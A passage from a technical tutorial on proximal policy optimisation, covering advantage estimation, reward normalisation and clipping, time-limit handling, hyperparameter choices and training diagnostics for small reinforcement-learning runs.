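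Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise between the two. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average the estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and give each a weight λ times that of the one before. The average simplifies to a sum of TD errors. For a rollout of T steps it is

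$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

The last term has the exponent T − t − 1, which the PPO paper misprints as T − t + 1. At the final step, where t is T − 1, the correct exponent is 0 and the misprinted one is 2.

With λ at 0, GAE is the TD error alone. With λ at 1, it is the discounted return minus the critic's prediction. The 2015 paper points out that a λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a discount factor γ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic. This assumes, as Andrychowicz and colleagues also do, that the designer wants the undiscounted sum of rewards and uses the discount only to reduce noise. Discounting therefore already changes the objective, and it can alter which behaviour scores highest.

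### A three-step episode

Suppose an episode has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, then ends. The critic estimates the values of the three states as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Gamma is 0.99 and λ is 0.95, so γλ is 0.9405. The value after the episode ends is zero, because no rewards can follow.

The TD errors are

- 0 + 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094
- 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.192
- 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2

The program computes the advantages from the last step backwards. The third advantage is 0.2, the second is 0.192 + 0.9405 × 0.2 = 0.380, and the first is 0.094 + 0.9405 × 0.380 = 0.451. The critic's target for each state is its old prediction plus the advantage.

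| Step | Reward | Critic's value | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Critic's target, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first action gets the largest advantage although the reward came two steps later, because the critic had underestimated the first state most.

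Early in training, GAE discounts distant rewards more heavily than γ alone would. An untrained critic predicts values near zero, so each TD error is roughly the reward, and the advantage is roughly a sum of rewards discounted by γλ instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of its size, compared with 61 per cent under γ alone. The horizon, measured as 1/(1 − discount), shrinks from 100 steps to about 17. The difference fades as the critic learns and its predictions begin to account for distant rewards. A run that stops before then has partly tested a more heavily discounted version of the reward. If the important rewards come late in an episode, the run is worth repeating with λ close to 1.

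Most programs compute the advantages once per batch, so the advantages become outdated as the critic changes. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by recomputing them before each pass through the data. They also found that a λ of 0.9 worked well on all five robots, though this value shortens the initial horizon further, to about 9 steps.

### Normalising advantages

Before computing the policy's loss, most PPO programs subtract the mean of the advantages and divide by their standard deviation:

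$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\hat A_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The standard code normalises advantages separately for each minibatch, the small group of samples used for one gradient step, according to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track).

Normalisation largely cancels the overall scale of the reward. In the three-step example, the normalised advantages are 1.02, 0.34 and −1.36. If all the rewards and critic values were 100 times larger, the advantages would be too, but the normalised advantages would be the same. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that multiplying a set of numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves their normalised values unchanged. The entropy bonus also keeps about the same weight relative to the reward, which makes reward functions of different scales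 easier to compare.

Normalising the advantages does not protect the critic from a change in reward scale. Programs normally compute the critic's targets from the raw advantages, as *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) specifies for its own PPO training. If rewards are 100 times larger, the critic has to predict returns 100 times larger, and its squared error is 10,000 times larger. Early in a run, normalisation also does not fully cancel the change of scale in the policy's loss, because an untrained critic's predictions do not grow with the reward.

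Subtracting the mean can reverse the sign of an advantage. The third action in the example earned the reward and had an advantage of 0.2, but normalisation changes this to −1.36, so PPO would make the action less likely. This is an extreme case with only three samples. In a large batch with an accurate critic, the mean is close to zero and subtracting it changes little.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cause trouble when the rewards differ only slightly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a paper on language models, compares rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Normalising either set gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a trivial difference in quality has the same effect as a large one. With only two samples, any two different rewards become +1 and −1. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that small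 minibatches give noisy means and standard deviations.

Similar inflation can occur late in training. As the policy approaches its best performance, advantages should shrink and updates should become smaller, but normalisation scales the remaining advantages back up. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) removed normalisation from PPO training of a language model and got about the same training reward, with better results on held-out mathematics problems. The same arithmetic applies in a small environment, so a policy that has nearly maximised its reward may continue to change in response to noise.

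Results from experiments with simulated robots differ on whether normalisation improves performance. Andrychowicz and colleagues found little effect, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* found that it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO more than 4.3 million times on five robots, with 625 combinations of settings for each version. Normalising per minibatch raised the best performance but also made performance depend more on tuning for each robot. This is surprising, because a main argument for normalisation is that it should reduce the need for tuning. In a reward experiment, it is safest to use the same normalisation setting in every run.

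### Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation

Many programs also rescale the reward before it reaches the critic. In the standard procedure, as Engstrom and colleagues describe it, the program keeps a running sum of rewards, multiplying the old sum by gamma at each step and adding the new reward. It tracks the standard deviation of this sum over the whole run and divides each reward by that standard deviation, without subtracting a mean.

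The divisor changes during training, so the same event can earn a different processed reward early and late in a run. Dividing every reward by the same constant would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The variation is largest when rewards are rare. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 steps without any reward and then earns its first, of size R. The running sum has been zero 10,000 times and R once, so its standard deviation is about R/100. The processed reward is therefore about 100 whether R was 0.01 or 50, and the size the designer chose has no effect on this first update. Many programs also clip rewards at 10, which would make the processed reward 10 in both cases.

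*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* found that scaling rewards more than doubled the average reward on the hopper, walker and humanoid robots, and that dividing by a fixed constant worked just as well as dividing by the running standard deviation. The paper suggests that scaling helps by bringing rewards to a similar size to the critic's initial predictions, so that neither dominates the first advantages. For testing a reward, the fixed constant seems the better choice, because a given reward then scales to the same value throughout the run.

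Some programs normalise the critic's targets instead of the reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues found this crucial on the half cheetah and the humanoid, slightly helpful on the hopper and the ant, and significantly harmful on the walker. They could not say why it mattered so much, but suspected that it changes how fast the critic learns.

### Clipping rewards

PPO programs for Atari video games usually replace each reward with its sign, so every positive reward becomes 1 and every negative reward becomes −1. This lets one learning rate work across many games. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* that the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball.

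The drawback of clipping is that a reward of 100 has the same effect as a reward of 1. In the four-square example, the rabbit's original policy has an average return of −1.9, so pacing between A and B for a return of zero is better. Clipping reduces the carrot's reward from 10 to 1 and changes the hazard's from −100 to −1. The same policy then averages 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71, so accepting a 10 per cent chance of the hazard becomes better than pacing.

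Clipping rewards to their sign also enlarges small ones. Suppose a robot gets +1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.001 per step for energy use. The table compares the undiscounted returns of an episode that reaches the goal on step 50 and one that ends in a fall on step 5.

| Episode | Goal reward | Energy cost | Raw total | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal on step 50 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −48 |
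| Falls on step 5 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −5 |

The energy cost becomes −1 on every step except the one that reaches the goal, and falling over at once becomes the better result.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if all the non-zero rewards in a game are above 1, clipping changes the objective to collecting rewards as often as possible, regardless of their size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that this objective suits the design of many Atari games, which may explain why agents trained with clipped rewards score so well on them. It doesn't suit Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost is worth several times as much as a pellet. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) trained agents on this game using Double DQN rather than PPO. The agent with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while an agent with unclipped rewards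 and normalised value targets learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

Atari programs alter the reward in two other ways. They usually repeat each action for four frames and add up the rewards, so if clipping comes afterwards, several rewards in one group of frames count as one. Many also treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode, so an agent that loses a life also loses all its later rewards, even if the game itself has no penalty for losing a life.

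Programs for simulated robots use a milder form of clipping. They divide the reward by a running standard deviation, then limit the result to between −10 and 10. Only unusually large rewards reach the limit, but these may be the ones the designer cares about most. If the standard deviation is 2, a bonus of 100 for finishing the task becomes 50 and is then clipped to 10, as though the designer had set it to 20. The ICLR Blog Track guide finds no clear evidence that this clipping helps learning, so switching it off should do little harm.

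Compressing only the critic's targets is a gentler way to handle large rewards. Sullivan and colleagues tested symlog, a function that replaces a target x with the natural logarithm of |x| + 1, keeping the sign of x. A return of 100 becomes 4.6 and a return of 1 becomes 0.69. The program reverses the transformation before it computes advantages, so the policy still optimises the original reward. Symlog greatly improved PPO on 57 Atari games without reward clipping. On robot tasks whose rewards already had a moderate scale, PPO with symlog did slightly worse than plain PPO.

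### Time limits

Most simulated environments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. The program can treat this time limit as a true ending and set the value of everything afterwards to zero, as it would if the robot had fallen over. Or it can bootstrap, which means using the critic's prediction for the next state in place of the missing rewards. PPO already bootstraps when a batch ends in the middle of an episode.

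Bootstrapping at a time limit can greatly change the advantages. Suppose a time limit had stopped the three-step example and the critic valued the next state at 0.9. With bootstrapping, the last TD error is 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.09 instead of 0.2. The three advantages become 1.24, 1.22 and 1.09, compared with 0.45, 0.38 and 0.20.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same reward can produce different behaviour depending on this choice. Their gridworld has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and every episode stops after three steps. They trained three versions of a simple agent that stores its value estimates in a table:

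- With the limit as a true ending, the agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too few steps left to get there.
- With the remaining time added to its observations, it stood still when it could not reach a goal in time.
- With bootstrapping at the limit, it headed for the more valuable goal.

If the designer cares about performance within a fixed period, the time limit is part of the task, and the policy and critic should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit exists only to restart the simulation from varied states, the program should bootstrap. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot this way with PPO on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they instead trained it to travel as far as possible in a fixed period, with the remaining time as an input to the policy, it learned to throw itself forward just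 before the end.

Treating a time limit as a true ending distorts values most when the limit is short. Suppose a robot earns 1 on every step and could continue for ever. With gamma at 0.99, its true value is always 100, but if the program treats the limit as a true ending, the value appears to be only 9.6 with 10 steps left. A critic that does not receive the remaining time as an input cannot distinguish these states from earlier ones, so it learns an average, which is about 90 with a limit of 1,000 steps but only 37 with a limit of 100. The smaller error with long limits probably explains why Andrychowicz and colleagues, whose experiments all had limits of 1,000 steps, found that correct handling made no difference. Their result may not hold if a designer shortens episodes to save computation.

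The official PPO code does not bootstrap at time limits, and the ICLR Blog Track guide copied this flaw to reproduce the official results. Anyone who starts from such code should check how it treats a time-out. But bootstrapping also carries any error in the critic's prediction for the next state directly into the advantages.

### A constant added to every step

Designers often add a constant to the reward, such as a bonus for staying upright or a penalty for taking time. If the constant is c, an episode of T steps gains

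$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With gamma at 0.99, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds 9.6c to the discounted return of a 10-step episode, 63.4c for 100 steps and 100c for 1,000 steps. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short episodes, including those that end in failure. With a penalty of 1 per step and no other reward, a robot that stands forever has a return of −100, while one that falls on the first step and ends the episode has a return of −1.

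In the four-square example, gamma is 0.9 and the direct route to the carrot takes two steps, so its return is 9 + 1.9c. Pacing between A and B forever returns 10c, so any bonus above about 1.11 per step makes pacing better. If the program treats a ten-step limit as a true ending, pacing returns 6.5c, and the bonus has to exceed about 1.95.

Normalising the advantages does not remove this effect. With c at 1 and gamma at 0.99, a 100-step episode gains about 54 more than a 10-step episode from the same starting state, and subtracting their mean from all the advantages in the batch leaves that gap in place. The standard reward scaling does not introduce the same effect, because it only divides. If it also subtracted the average reward, it would shift the reward at every step by the same amount, and that amount would change as the policy improved.

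Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best if every episode has the same length, or if episodes never end and the program bootstraps at time limits. In both cases, every policy's return changes by the same amount. The constant can still slow learning, because the critic has to learn the offset before its predictions are useful. *Return-based Scaling* describes an Atari game in which a large negative reward at every step delayed the learning of values.

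### What to log

The debugging figures in the official PPO code are the policy loss, the critic's loss, the entropy, the share of samples that the clip affected and the approximate KL divergence. These figures describe the optimisation but don't show which behaviour earns the policy its reward. To see that, a designer needs three more records for each episode.

The environment's own code should record the raw reward before any wrapper changes it, along with how long the episode lasted and whether it ended in success, in failure or at the time limit. If a wrapper treats each lost life as the end of an episode, the log should still cover the whole game.

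A total raw reward of 100 might come from walking forward, or from standing still and collecting a bonus for staying upright. Separate totals for each component, such as progress, survival and energy use, show which of the two happened.

**The reward after processing** is the number that PPO receives. It is a poor basis for comparing runs, because dividing by a running standard deviation can make a reward function and a copy ten times larger look identical. It is useful when compared with the raw reward from the same run. If the raw and processed rewards rank two episodes differently, as they do for the robot with the energy penalty, the processing has changed the objective. The log should also include any running divisor, so that the designer can tell a change in behaviour from a change in scale.

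## Settings for a small training run

A PPO program has a dozen or more settings, or hyperparameters, that the designer chooses before the run starts. They determine how much experience goes into each update, how far the policy moves and how many updates fit into the run. A run of 100,000 steps allows few updates, so it helps to count them first.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose the program runs four copies of the environment side by side. One iteration then goes like this:

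1. The policy picks an action in each of the four copies, and the program repeats this for 128 steps. The batch holds 4 × 128 = 512 samples.
2. The program computes an advantage and a critic's target for each sample.
3. It shuffles the samples, splits them into four minibatches of 128 and takes one gradient step on each. One full pass through the batch is an epoch.
4. It runs four epochs, which makes 16 gradient steps, and then discards the batch.

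A budget of 100,000 steps covers 195 complete iterations, or 3,120 gradient steps.

The rollout length does not have to match the episode length. When an episode ends, that copy of the environment restarts immediately. An unfinished episode continues in the next iteration, and the critic's prediction replaces the rewards not yet collected. The ICLR Blog Track guide notes that PPO can therefore learn in Atari games whose episodes last up to 100,000 steps. The guide also lists common mistakes. Some programs collect one whole episode at a time, which is inefficient and takes a lot of memory when episodes are long. Others use the whole batch for every gradient step, or draw each minibatch at random, which can leave some samples unused.

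The number of episodes matters as well. If each episode lasts 200 steps, the run contains only 500 episodes, and each iteration collects two or three. A policy that reaches the goal in 1% of episodes will do so about once every 39 iterations. PPO then takes 16 gradient steps on that batch and discards it. Unless those steps make success noticeably more likely, the run will contain about five successes, and a poor result may have little to do with the reward function.

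### Other ways to spend the same steps

The official PPO code has one set of defaults for Atari games and another for simulated robots. Running many more environments in parallel has become common since simulators began to run on graphics processors. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) used a language model to write reward functions and observations for small gridworlds. They tested each candidate by training PPO on it in 8,192 environments at once.

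| | Small example | Official Atari | Official robotics | Parallel gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8,192 |
| Steps in each per iteration | 128 | 128 | 2,048 | 16 |
| Samples per iteration | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Minibatch size | 128 | 256 | 64 | 8,192 |
| Epochs | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient steps per iteration | 16 | 16 | 320 | 16 |
| Complete iterations in 100,000 steps | 195 | 97 | 48 | 0 |
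| Gradient steps in 100,000 steps | 3,120 | 1,552 | 15,360 | 0 |

The robotics settings take almost five times as many gradient steps as the small example from the same amount of experience. This makes sense when the simulator is slow and the network is small, because gradient steps then take little time compared with collecting data. But the policy gets fresh data only 48 times, and each sample is up to 320 gradient steps out of date by the time PPO discards it.

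The parallel design, by contrast, collects fresh data so quickly that one epoch is enough, and each gradient step averages over 8,192 samples. Jaswal and colleagues could therefore use a learning rate of 0.001, about three times the usual value. Their final test on the easiest task ran for 2 million steps, and the trained policies succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes, averaged over ten seeds. If the 2 million steps include all the environments, training took only 15 iterations and 240 gradient steps. These settings are no use for a small run on an ordinary processor, because 100,000 steps would not fill even one batch.

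Short rollouts also depend more on the critic, because GAE can add up TD errors only within a rollout. With gamma at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, the first action of a 16-step rollout loses about 37 per cent of its total GAE weight, which would have gone to later steps. With 128 steps it loses less than 0.1 per cent. Andrychowicz and colleagues treated the number of samples per iteration and the number of environments as separate settings, and found that adding environments, which shortens each rollout, sharply reduced performance on some robots. The ICLR Blog Track guide argues that wall-clock time matters more than the number of steps, and cites Brax, a simulator that can train similar robots in about a minute with 2,048 environments and 20-step rollouts. Many environments with short rollouts can suit a run limited by time, but when the limit is the number of steps, a few environments with rollouts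 of 100 steps or more are the safer choice.

### Starting values

The values below come mostly from the official code and from Andrychowicz and colleagues. The symptoms are typical, but several settings can cause the same one, so a symptom can only narrow down the cause.

| Setting | Start with | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | Return rises very slowly, KL divergence stays near zero | KL divergence jumps, return collapses |
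| Learning-rate decay | Linear, to zero at the end of the run | Return still fluctuates at the end | Learning stops while the return is still rising |
| Discount factor (gamma) | 0.99 | Policy ignores delayed rewards | Noisy advantages, slow learning |
| GAE's λ | 0.95 | Errors in the critic distort the advantages | Noisy advantages |
| Clip range (ε) | 0.2 | Slow improvement, many clipped samples | Return varies widely between iterations |
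| Entropy bonus | 0.01 for discrete actions, 0 for continuous | Policy settles early on one behaviour | Actions stay close to random |
| Epochs | 4 | Slow learning from each batch | KL divergence climbs during each batch |
| Samples per iteration | 512 to 2,048 | Updates follow chance events | Too few iterations in the budget |
| Minibatch size | 64 to 128 | Noisy gradient steps | Few gradient steps per epoch |
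| Gradient clipping | 0.5 | Little effect, or slower learning | An unusual batch causes a sudden large step |
| Hidden layers | Two of 64 units, separate for policy and critic | Return levels off early | Slower, sometimes less stable learning |
| Starting weights of the policy's last layer | 1/100 of the usual scale | Rarely a problem | Policy favours some actions before it has learned anything |
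| Starting spread of continuous actions | 0.5, for actions between −1 and 1 | Little exploration | Many actions hit the limits |

Gradient clipping here has nothing to do with the clip range. It shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.5.

The best value for a setting can be far from the starting value. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM via A Unified Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2025) varied the learning rate and the clip range separately on an air-traffic task. A learning rate of 0.0001, a third of the usual value, was already high enough to make the reward oscillate. Clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.2 slowed learning, and 0.5 made it erratic. The paper's final clip range was above the usual default.

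Stopping a long run early gives a different result from planning a short one, because the learning rate decays over the planned length of the run. At step 100,000, a run planned for a million steps still has 90 per cent of its starting learning rate, while the rate in a run planned for 100,000 steps has fallen to zero.

### The settings with the strongest evidence

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested more than 50 choices on five simulated robots. When they drew all the choices at random, the agents barely learned, so they sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, keeping everything else close to the official code. They varied the learning rate in every group because it interacts with many other settings. They ran each combination with three seeds, for one or two million steps per seed. The score was the average return over the whole of training, so it favoured settings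 that made agents learn quickly, which a small run also needs. For each value of a setting, they reported the 95th percentile of scores, which is roughly the best score a designer could expect from trying 20 random combinations of the other settings in the group.

Performance depended most strongly on the learning rate and the discount factor, although values of 0.0003 and 0.99 respectively did reasonably well on all five robots. The discount factor also changes the objective, so in a reward experiment it belongs with the reward function as much as with the optimiser.

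McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *SoK*, a cybersecurity study that trained PPO to defend a simulated network of 13 computers. They compared a default setup with three others that each changed one setting, and trained 20 agents on each for 2.5 million steps. Changing a single setting drastically altered final performance. The default agents and those with a different clip range had levelled off by the end, while those with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving and varied more from seed to seed. The effect of a change depends on its size, so testing one alternative value per setting cannot show which setting matters most. The results do show that a run long enough for one learning rate may be too short for another.

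Evidence from a wider range of tasks is less consistent. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared several reinforcement learning algorithms. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm across 54 Atari games, but the most important setting varied across 57 continuous-control tasks. Usually one or two settings accounted for most of the differences, but they were not always the ones that designers normally tune. If three learning rates haven't helped, it makes sense to change a different setting before trying a fourth.

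For continuous actions, the starting policy matters almost as much. Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results when the first actions were centred on zero, whatever the robot observed, with a fairly small spread. Making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller achieves most of this, and that change alone raised performance on the humanoid by 66 per cent. A starting standard deviation of 0.5 worked best on every robot except the hopper, which did better with a larger one. The official code starts at 1. Because the robots accept actions between −1 and 1, about 32 per cent of the first actions fall outside the limits at that setting, compared with 5 per cent at 0.5. The official code clips these actions to the limits, so the policy explores the extremes more than the values in between.

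The studies disagree about normalising observations, which means subtracting each input's running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. Andrychowicz and colleagues found this crucial on every robot except the hopper. Adkins and colleagues found a negligible effect on performance, although four of their five robots were also in the earlier study. They used a different simulator and left out the humanoid, and their search over a very wide range of learning rates may have made up for badly scaled inputs. In a small gridworld, the designer can avoid this choice by scaling every input to between 0 and 1 from the start. Some scaling is necessary. When the ICLR Blog Track team left image pixels at values up to 255, the KL divergence exploded at the first policy update.

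The number of samples per iteration and going over each batch more than once also made a clear difference to Andrychowicz and colleagues' results, and they recommend tuning the number of samples. The number of epochs that works depends on how the program limits the policy's movement. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) tested this on a grid problem with a variant of PPO that also has a KL penalty. Removing the clip made little difference with four epochs per batch, but made training unstable with eight and caused it to fail with 16 or 32. Removing the KL penalty instead also did little harm at four epochs, but at 16 and 32 the policy stopped improving at a worse level. These are averages over only three seeds, but the pattern is what one would expect from the clipped objective. Four epochs leave a margin for error in the other settings.

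Several settings can stay at their defaults. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that gradient clipping helped slightly and that the exact threshold hardly mattered. Reducing the learning rate to zero over the run helped on four of the five robots, but only the ant improved much, by 15 per cent. Larger minibatches did no harm within the range they tried.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, also made little difference in that study, which compared Adam with RMSprop. But the study measured how well each optimiser could do, and an optimiser can also affect reliability. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of this by Yaremenko and colleagues. For each test problem, the designer first chooses a policy and its cost, then constructs an environment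 in which that policy is provably optimal. A trained policy's cost can then be divided by the lowest possible cost, so that 1 is perfect and 2 is double the minimum.

The test covered 160 such problems, with PPO trained using Adam on 80 and RAdam, a close relative, on the other 80. The variance of the results was 2.59 times larger with one optimiser than with the other, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. Ouerdane and colleagues stress that this evidence does not show either optimiser to be better. The statistical test assumes the results follow a bell curve, though, and a few severe failures could inflate both the ratio and its apparent certainty. The two optimisers were also used on different problems. The practical advice for a small run is to use the same optimiser throughout.

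### How far one set of values will carry

Adkins and colleagues asked how much PPO gains from tuning for each task separately. They varied four settings: the policy's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, λ and the size of the entropy bonus. With five values for each, this gave the 625 combinations mentioned earlier, and every combination ran 200 times on every robot for 3 million steps. They rescaled the scores so that robots with large and small returns were comparable, and defined sensitivity as

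$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \max_{h} \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_{h} \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \Gamma(e,h)$$

Here E is the set of environments, h is a combination of settings and Γ is the rescaled score. The first term uses the best combination for each environment, and the second uses the best single combination for all of them. Suppose combination A scores 1.0 in one environment and 0.2 in another, and combination B scores 0.7 and 0.9. Tuning separately means using A for the first environment and B for the second, which gives an average of 0.95. The best single choice is B, with an average of 0.8, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

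PPO was considerably sensitive to its settings, even across five fairly similar robots. Some combinations of settings that ranked near the top for the half cheetah did poorly on a swimming robot. Others did well on both, so a sensible compromise exists, but settings copied from a paper on a different task may be far from it.

They also counted how many of the four settings a designer has to tune per task to get within 5 per cent of the best score. Some versions of PPO gained almost nothing from tuning a fourth setting, while in others every extra setting helped about equally. The number therefore depends on details such as how the program normalises advantages. Both measures also depend on the tasks and the range of values searched, which here included some that no experienced designer would try, such as an entropy bonus of 10.

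Papers often omit their training settings entirely. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that 21 reported no hyperparameters and another 24 reported only some.

### The entropy bonus

The evidence on the entropy bonus conflicts more than the evidence on any other setting. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no significant benefit except on the half-cheetah task, where every method of keeping the policy random or close to an earlier one helped, and the target level hardly mattered. They suspect that the benefit came from a strong effect early in training. They suggest that on the other tasks, the carefully chosen starting policy already explored enough to make the bonus redundant.

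Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, got almost the opposite result. They trained agents to break into simulated networks of five to eight computers, and ran a 250-trial search for each version of PPO. For plain PPO, the entropy bonus accounted for about half of the variation between trials, more than any other setting. The best value was 0.1, ten times the Atari default and the highest value they tried.

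The entropy bonus probably mattered so much because each observation contains only the result of the latest action. If the agent scans one computer and then another, it can no longer see the first result. A policy without memory that always chooses the same action for the same observation can repeat itself forever, and only randomness can break the loop. When Simon and colleagues gave the policy a stack of recent observations, or a running record of everything it had found, the entropy bonus mattered far less. With the stack, the best value for the bonus was 0.01. With the running record, PPO also learned up to four times faster than the other versions. The half-of-the-variation figure needs some caution because the search concentrated on promising values and stopped weak trials early, so it did not cover the range evenly.

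The robots in the other study did not have this problem because their observations described their current position and movement well enough to choose the next action. The two results are therefore compatible, and a strong need for randomness can be a sign that the observations leave something out. If they do, adding the missing information is a better fix than a larger bonus. Missing information can also make a good reward look bad. On the middle task of Jaswal and colleagues' three gridworlds, searching for a better reward with the original observations led to 19 per cent success, while searching for the reward and observations together led to 99 per cent.

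For discrete actions, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 is a reasonable start. With four actions, the entropy is at most 1.39, so the bonus adds at most 0.014 per sample, while normalised advantages are typically around 1 in size. The bonus matters most before the agent has found any reward. The advantages are then mostly noise, and the bonus is the only steady influence on the policy, keeping it from drifting towards an arbitrary action. A coefficient of 0.1 can add up to 0.14 per sample and may keep a trained policy visibly random, so it is worth lowering once the policy finds the reward regularly.

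### Separate or shared networks

The official code lets the policy and the critic share a network by default, except on robot tasks. In the ICLR Blog Track guide, separate networks clearly did better on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. Sharing saves computation when the input is an image and most of the work goes into processing it, but it saves very little in a small environment. With eight inputs, four actions and two hidden layers of 64 units, each network has only about 5,000 weights.

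If the policy and critic are separate networks, they can also have different sizes. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the best policy width depended on the robot and that a poor choice could make results much worse, while a wide critic never did. The half cheetah did best with 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy and 256 in the critic. Jaswal and colleagues used a similar shape for a robot arm, with four layers of 32 units for the policy and five of 256 for the critic. In the larger study, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, two hidden layers were enough for all five robots, and tanh was the best activation function, while ReLU, the usual choice in other kinds of network, was the worst.

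### Reading the diagnostics

The first check is that every probability ratio should equal 1 on the first minibatch of the first epoch. If any differ, the program is not reconstructing the probabilities it used during the rollout, and the rest of the log is not worth reading until this is fixed. The second check is to run the program on a task with a known result before trying a new reward. The ICLR Blog Track guide uses a score of 400 in the Atari game Breakout, but that takes hours, so balancing a pole is more practical for a small setup.

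**KL divergence** shows how far the policy moved on each batch. In the guide's experience, it generally stays below 0.02, and a much higher value usually means that the policy is changing too fast because of a bug. An overly high learning rate or too many epochs can have the same effect. The simplest estimate averages the negative log of the ratio r, but individual samples vary widely and can be negative. A less noisy estimate averages

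$$(r - 1) - \log r$$

which is never negative. Take two samples with ratios of 1.2 and 0.8. The simple estimate gives −0.182 and 0.223, and the second gives 0.018 and 0.023. Both pairs average 0.020, but the second pair barely varies, which helps when batches are small.

**The clipped fraction** is the share of samples whose ratio is outside the clip range. If it stays at zero for the whole run, the clip never takes effect, and the learning rate or number of epochs can be raised. If it is large by the second epoch, the later epochs use only part of the batch. Most programs also count ratios that left the range in the wrong direction, which still have a gradient, so the figure somewhat overstates how many samples no longer have one.

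**Entropy** should start near its maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of actions (about 1.39 for four actions), and fall gradually. If it is still near the maximum after 50 iterations, the policy has learned almost nothing. If it drops close to zero in the first few iterations, the policy has settled on one behaviour after very little data and will hardly explore for the rest of the run. For continuous actions, entropy depends on the spread of the bell curve, and a negative value is not an error. In one dimension, entropy is 1.42 for a standard deviation of 1 and becomes negative when the standard deviation falls below about 0.24.

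**Explained variance** shows how well the critic predicts its targets:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(V^{\text{targ}} - V)}{\text{Var}(V^{\text{targ}})}$$

An explained variance of 1 means that the critic accounts for all the differences between states, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. The value usually starts near zero and rises as the critic learns. If it stays near zero while the policy's return is changing, the advantages are little better than raw returns, and a higher learning rate or a wider network for the critic may help. Explained variance ignores constant errors, so a critic whose predictions are all exactly 10 too high still has an explained variance of 1. It is also misleading when the targets hardly differ. In the three-step episode used earlier, the targets were 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00, and the critic's predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 have an explained variance of about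 −27, although none of them is off by more than 0.46.

These figures are most useful in combination. If the return is flat, the entropy is still at its maximum and the KL divergence is near zero, then probably either the policy has never received a reward or the learning rate is far too low. In the first case, the raw reward log contains only zeros. If the return is flat but the entropy has collapsed, the policy settled on some behaviour early and stopped exploring. If the return was rising and then fell sharply, a jump in the KL divergence just before the fall suggests that an update was too large.

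**Episode length** often explains a change in the return, especially when the reward includes a survival bonus. The average length can be misleading at the start of a run because short episodes finish first. With a limit of 1,000 steps per episode and rollouts of 128 steps, no episode can reach the limit before the eighth iteration. Until then, the log contains only episodes that ended early, so the average length will rise afterwards even if the policy has not changed.

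## Setting up a reward experiment

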